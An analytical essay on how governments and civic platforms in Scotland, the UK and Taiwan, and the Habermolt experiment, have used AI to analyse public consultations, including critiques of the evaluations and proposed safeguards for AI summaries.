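In the winter of 2024–25, Scottish ministers asked the public how to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as Botox injections. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* reports 2,207 responses. About 17 per cent came from the unregulated part of the trade, such as beauty salons, which the proposals would affect most.

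Scottish Government officials analysed the written answers with Consult, a tool built by the UK government's Incubator for AI. They wanted to save staff time and the cost of outside analysts. Consult reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, which officials can merge, split or add to. A language model then tags each answer with the themes it contains. This was the tool's first use on a live consultation, so officials still read every answer and corrected the tags.

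The corrections provided the main measure of success. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, used them to calculate an F1 score for each answer:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct tags}}{2\times\text{correct tags}+\text{wrong tags}+\text{missed tags}}$$

If Consult finds one of an answer's two themes and adds no wrong ones, the score is 0.67. The average score was 0.76, and officials left the tags unchanged for 60 per cent of answers. Two human reviewers also disagreed on some tags in an earlier trial, scoring 0.81 against each other.

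Consult was much worse than officials at detecting arguments missing from its list of themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, compared with officials' 793. Some of the officials' uses were mistakes, but others marked arguments missing from the list. Unusual arguments are therefore the most likely to be lost if officials stop reading every answer. Officials later noticed that most of the missing themes were in a longer draft list that Consult had condensed, so keeping more of that list might help.

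Makinson and colleagues conclude that Consult's errors had little effect on the ranking of themes. That is true of most themes, but in the question they use as an illustration, the top theme changed, so a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer from Consult than from officials. Consult found theme A in 318 answers and theme B in 277, whereas officials found A in 250 and B in 329.

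The government then published revised proposals. It had also met many of the people affected, including 71 practitioners from outside the healthcare professions at two events, so the written answers were only one possible reason for the changes.

### Disability benefits in the UK

In March 2025, the UK government opened a consultation on benefits for disabled people and people with health conditions. One of its plans was to tighten the rules for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025) reports 47,983 responses. More than two thirds answered questions written by campaigners instead of the department's own.

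The department used Consult after a much larger test, in which 125 people checked 87,738 answers. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which is separate from the Scottish report, gives the tool an F1 score of 0.816 against a single reviewer, compared with 0.710 for two reviewers against each other. The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process at this task.

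The scores are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. Reviewers saw Consult's tags before making their own judgement, so a reviewer who saved them without much thought counted as agreeing. Half the reviews took 19 seconds or less. The two scores also come from different phases of the test, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes in between, which may have made the second phase easier. On answers from one of the campaigns, Consult scored between 0.42 and 0.46 in the first phase and about 0.86 in the second. An increase this large may be due more to the themes or the reviewing than to the tool's ability.

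The Incubator was also evaluating its own product. A fairer test would compare Consult's tags with those chosen by people who had not seen them. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute included a blind comparison when they evaluated a similar tool they had developed together.

The benefits test checked for unequal treatment. Reviewers changed the tags on 27.0 per cent of answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6 per cent of answers from those who reported none. This is good evidence that Consult tagged both groups' answers about equally well. It doesn't show whether the final list of themes included arguments that only a few people made.

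The consultation's critics were more concerned about its questions. Question 2 asked what support the department could offer people who would lose PIP under the new rules, which assumed the change would happen. Many people ignored the question and asked the government to keep the existing rules. Consult still identified this request as the leading theme. The department reports that "over half" of responses, 52 per cent, made it. Readers can see that this figure is wrong only because the department also published the counts, 5,917 of 12,526 responses to the question, which is 47 per cent.

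Critics of the Department for Work and Pensions' Green Paper consultation described faults that an F1 score can't measure. Disability Rights UK's *DWP launches entirely bogus Green Paper consultation* notes that the government left 12 of its 22 reforms out of the consultation. It also reproduces a complaint that the department had not said how many people would lose their benefit. DPO Forum (2025), which represents disabled people's organisations, argued that the consultation broke a legal principle that the public must be consulted while proposals are still at a formative stage. Amnesty International UK reported that officials had refused some disabled activists access.

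The government dropped the PIP change while the consultation was still open. The department doesn't say why, but Consult's analysis of the full set of responses came later, so it can't have been the reason. The government went ahead with other changes without waiting for the analysis. NSUN, a mental health network, records that a bill changing the health element of Universal Credit, another benefit, passed the House of Commons on 9 July. That was nine days after the consultation closed and about three months before the department published its findings.

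### Uber and scam advertisements in Taiwan

Taiwan started using software to look for agreement earlier than most countries. In 2015, the volunteer-run platform vTaiwan held a consultation on how to regulate Uber. It used Polis, a program that asks people to vote on one another's short comments and groups those who vote alike. The grouping uses statistics and needs no language model.

MIT Technology Review describes how participants on both sides refined their comments to win more votes, until seven had almost universal approval. One said that the government should set up "a fair regulatory regime", which is vague enough for both Uber and the taxi firms to accept. The software identified starting points like this one, but people still had to negotiate what "fair" meant. Audrey Tang, who later became Taiwan's first digital minister, took the comments into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and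 experts, and the government adopted regulations along similar lines.

It is unclear how much the software contributed even to that first stage. *Sorting a Public*, a study of the Uber consultation, explains that the algorithm's influence is hard to separate from the effects of the site's design, the users' behaviour and the issue itself.

In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry commissioned an online assembly on using AI against false information, including scam advertisements with faked videos of celebrities. The organisers also used AI to help run the assembly, which makes it relevant here. According to Participedia, they sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid responses, less than 1 per cent. In the end, 447 people took part in 44 small groups. They met on the automated discussion platform of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, according to the lab's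 *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*.

Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, says a language model then combined the groups' ideas into one package of policies. Participants voted on the package, and the organisers showed the result to members of parliament. In Tang's account, more than 85 per cent of participants were happy with the package, the rest could live with it, and the resulting law helped cut deepfake investment scams by more than 94 per cent.

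If this is right, it is the clearest case of an AI-assisted agreement that changed a law. Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation* confirms that a 2024 law imposes large fines on platforms that fail to remove such fakes. But the figures for satisfaction and scams come from Tang, whose ministry commissioned the assembly. Tang has said both that the law passed within two months and that it passed by July, four months later. Tang has also described the participants as "statistically the same as the wider polity", although Participedia reports that 12 of the 44 groups consisted of digital practitioners.

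Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Taiwan’s 2025 misinformation survey* found that investment scams were the kind of misinformation people encountered most often. This is compatible with a steep fall in deepfake advertisements, because scammers can use other methods, but such a fall does not show that online fraud as a whole has declined.

### AI agents that deliberate for people

In the consultations and the assembly, people contributed their own views. *Habermolt* describes a website where AI agents deliberate in place of their users, which is called AI-delegated deliberation. The approach aims to include people who don't have time to follow every discussion that affects them.

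Each agent keeps a written memory of its interviews with its user. At regular intervals it looks for open discussions and joins those for which it judges it has enough information, without asking the user first. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions, about 15 per agent. The site was an experiment with no stated link to any government's decisions, so mistakes had little consequence for its users.

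The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those based on a new interview about the topic averaged 0.649. Only 33 opinions were based on interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Agents with longer memories of their users did not write more distinctive opinions, and opinions from agents that users ran on their own software were just as similar to one another. These results are further, though indirect, evidence that agreement among agents partly reflects the language models behind them.

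*Habermolt* lets users edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to misrepresent them. Few users had ever corrected an opinion. The agents may have been accurate, but it seems more likely that people weren't checking, because there were so many opinions to read. When a user corrects an opinion, the agent usually updates its memory but doesn't change its earlier opinions in other discussions, so the user has to find more old mistakes if the agent has been more active.

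When an agent proposes a new statement, the software places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until each of those agents next reviews the discussion. This can change the site's consensus, so the leading statement may depend partly on rankings that neither the users nor their agents chose.

A direct test would be to have a sample of users rank the statements themselves, and then to compare the winner with the one their agents chose. *Habermolt* cites a 2025 paper by Jarrett and colleagues that proposes a similar standard, under which an agent represents someone well if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with that person present.

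Public bodies would also have to distinguish agents that speak for real people from those that don't. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, reports that the UK health department classified 77 per cent of almost 120,000 responses to a 2023 consultation as bot-generated. Almost all of these opposed restrictions on vapes. The department excluded these responses, but if it had missed them, even an accurate count of themes would have badly misrepresented public opinion.

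### What the organisers measured

| Case | Reported measures | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | Match between AI tags and officials' tags; time per answer | Whether respondents accepted the themes; how well small groups' views survived |
| Disability benefits, UK | The same match; accuracy by disability status | Whether respondents accepted the themes; whether the procedure was fair |
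| Scam advertisements, Taiwan | Satisfaction; a new law; fall in scams | Whether the AI's package was faithful to the groups' ideas; whose ideas it left out |
| Habermolt | AI judges' scores; similarity of opinions; number of corrections | Whether users endorsed the winning statements |

The organisers mostly measured what their systems made easy to record. The two government evaluations measured fidelity, a narrow form of correctness. They show how well the tags matched people's reading of the answers, but not whether the claims in those answers were true. Taiwan has the best evidence of endorsement and the only reported effect on the problem itself. Fairness to minorities received the least attention. The benefits consultation's check by disability status is useful, but most respondents who gave their status were disabled, so it barely tested how the tool treats a small group.

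No organiser reported testing procedural legitimacy. In the benefits case, outside groups tested it by comparing the consultation with legal standards. Courts can do this too. In January 2025, the High Court ruled an earlier consultation on disability benefits unlawful, partly because the department had not explained its proposals properly.

### Safeguards for AI summaries

In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck argues that governments that use AI to listen to the public should meet five conditions. Summaries should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, and let readers trace claims to their sources. The people represented should be able to challenge the summaries, and there should be a clear connection to a decision. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* turns similar ideas into a detailed design, though nobody has yet built and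 tested all of it.

The design splits a draft statement into clauses and links each one to the contributions it seems to come from. Similar wording doesn't prove a connection, so the system also rewrites the draft with a contribution left out. Suppose the draft on the voting age says "provided schools teach more about politics". If this condition disappears whenever one member's paragraph is left out, that paragraph is probably its source. Participants could then ask what their contribution had influenced, and readers could ask why a clause was there.

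Anyone who thinks a clause misrepresents them could challenge it in up to 100 words. The system would offer two or three alternative wordings, and a human facilitator would handle any remaining disputes. Each participant would get at least three challenges per round, and members of smaller groups would get more. In an example with 200 participants, 12 (6 per cent) want better access to transport for disabled people. Each of them would get 3 + 2 × (1 − 0.06), or almost five challenges. A member of a group making up 60 per cent of participants would get 3.8, so the smaller group's advantage is modest.

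Every draft must also state an unresolved conflict of values. A draft on the voting age might say that members still disagree about whether maturity matters more than having a say in one's future. Human auditors check whether the text represents people fairly, and participants vote on the final version. If a fifth of active participants object to an output, the group must reconsider it.

Some of these safeguards exist in practice, at least in part:

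- **Tracing:** Consult lets officials go from a theme to the original answers. This helps the government check the summary, but respondents don't get the same view.
- **Challenges:** Habermolt's users can correct their agents, though few do. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a commercial tool that analyses recorded conversations while participants are still in the room, so that they can dispute its conclusions. The post is a description of the product, not an evaluation.
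- **Disagreement:** Polis shows opposing groups, and Consult reports competing themes with their counts. Neither has to force them into one position.
- **Human audit:** Scottish officials checked every answer. The benefits department checked large samples, and many of the Scottish reviewers hoped to move to samples too.

Checking everything becomes harder as the number of participants grows. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* estimates that its design would cost only about $800 in computing for 50,000 participants but take more than 24 hours of facilitators' time. Checking only a sample can save much of that time, provided the sample includes extra answers from small groups and answers that were hard for the AI to classify. If 100 of 50,000 answers were similar, a purely random sample of 500 would probably contain at most one of them.

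Tracing can also make participants less frank. A benefit claimant, for example, may hold back details of an illness if others can follow a sentence in the summary back to them. One solution is to let each person trace their own contribution while only auditors can see all the links.

### Whether the result changes anything

The remaining safeguard, a stated link to a decision, doesn't depend on the software. Leighninger (2026), in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, reports that excellent processes often produce thoughtful recommendations that have no effect, while more modest ones sometimes change policy. Officials are more likely to act if they promise in advance to hold a vote on the recommendations or to reply by a certain date. It also helps if many people outside the meeting are paying attention, and if the decision comes soon afterwards.

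Despite its success with Uber, vTaiwan had no power to make the government respond. In notes published by the civic technology community g0v, a volunteer says that the platform gave citizens more dialogue with the government, but that this lack of power limited its effect on their trust.

An agreement's legitimacy is in doubt if it has no effect, but participants' ratings usually can't reflect this because people give them before they know what will happen. If 95 per cent of an assembly's members call it fair on the last day and the council then ignores their report without explanation, the rating remains 95 per cent. Yet the council has taken up people's time under a false impression and can still advertise that it consulted them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* argues firmly that AI deliberation systems should not be used where participants have no real influence.

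Officials don't have to follow an assembly's recommendations. The 447 people in Taiwan had no authority to make law for everyone else, and parliament was right to keep the final decision. A reasonable promise would state who will respond, when, and which parts of the policy could still change. After the response, the organisers could ask participants to rate the process again. The benefits department could not honestly have made such a promise about the reforms it had already settled.

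A consultation's influence on policy does not prove that its process was good. Taiwan's parliament may have acted quickly because voters were already angry about scams. A government can also adopt a recommendation because ministers already wanted it.

### Separating the AI's effect from everything else

Cases like these are good evidence that a government can sort tens of thousands of answers with AI. They reveal problems that might not appear in a laboratory, such as floods of bots and users who never check their agents. They also show demand for these tools. *Consult* (2026), a page of government guidance, says that departments have to join a waiting list for the tool and that a full rollout across government is planned for 2027.

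These cases can't show what difference the AI made, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Taiwan's participants might have been just as happy with a package written by a civil servant. Scottish officials might have revised their proposals in the same way after reading the answers without AI.

The effect of AI is unusually easy to test in a consultation, because two teams can analyse the same responses, one with the AI and one without. Each team would write its advice to ministers without seeing the other's. Respondents could then judge which advice represented them better, without knowing which team had written it. For an assembly, organisers could have a language model and a person each draft a package from the same ideas, then randomly assign participants to vote on one or the other. If the packages differed, organisers would also learn which of the participants' ideas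 were ones whose inclusion depended on the drafter.
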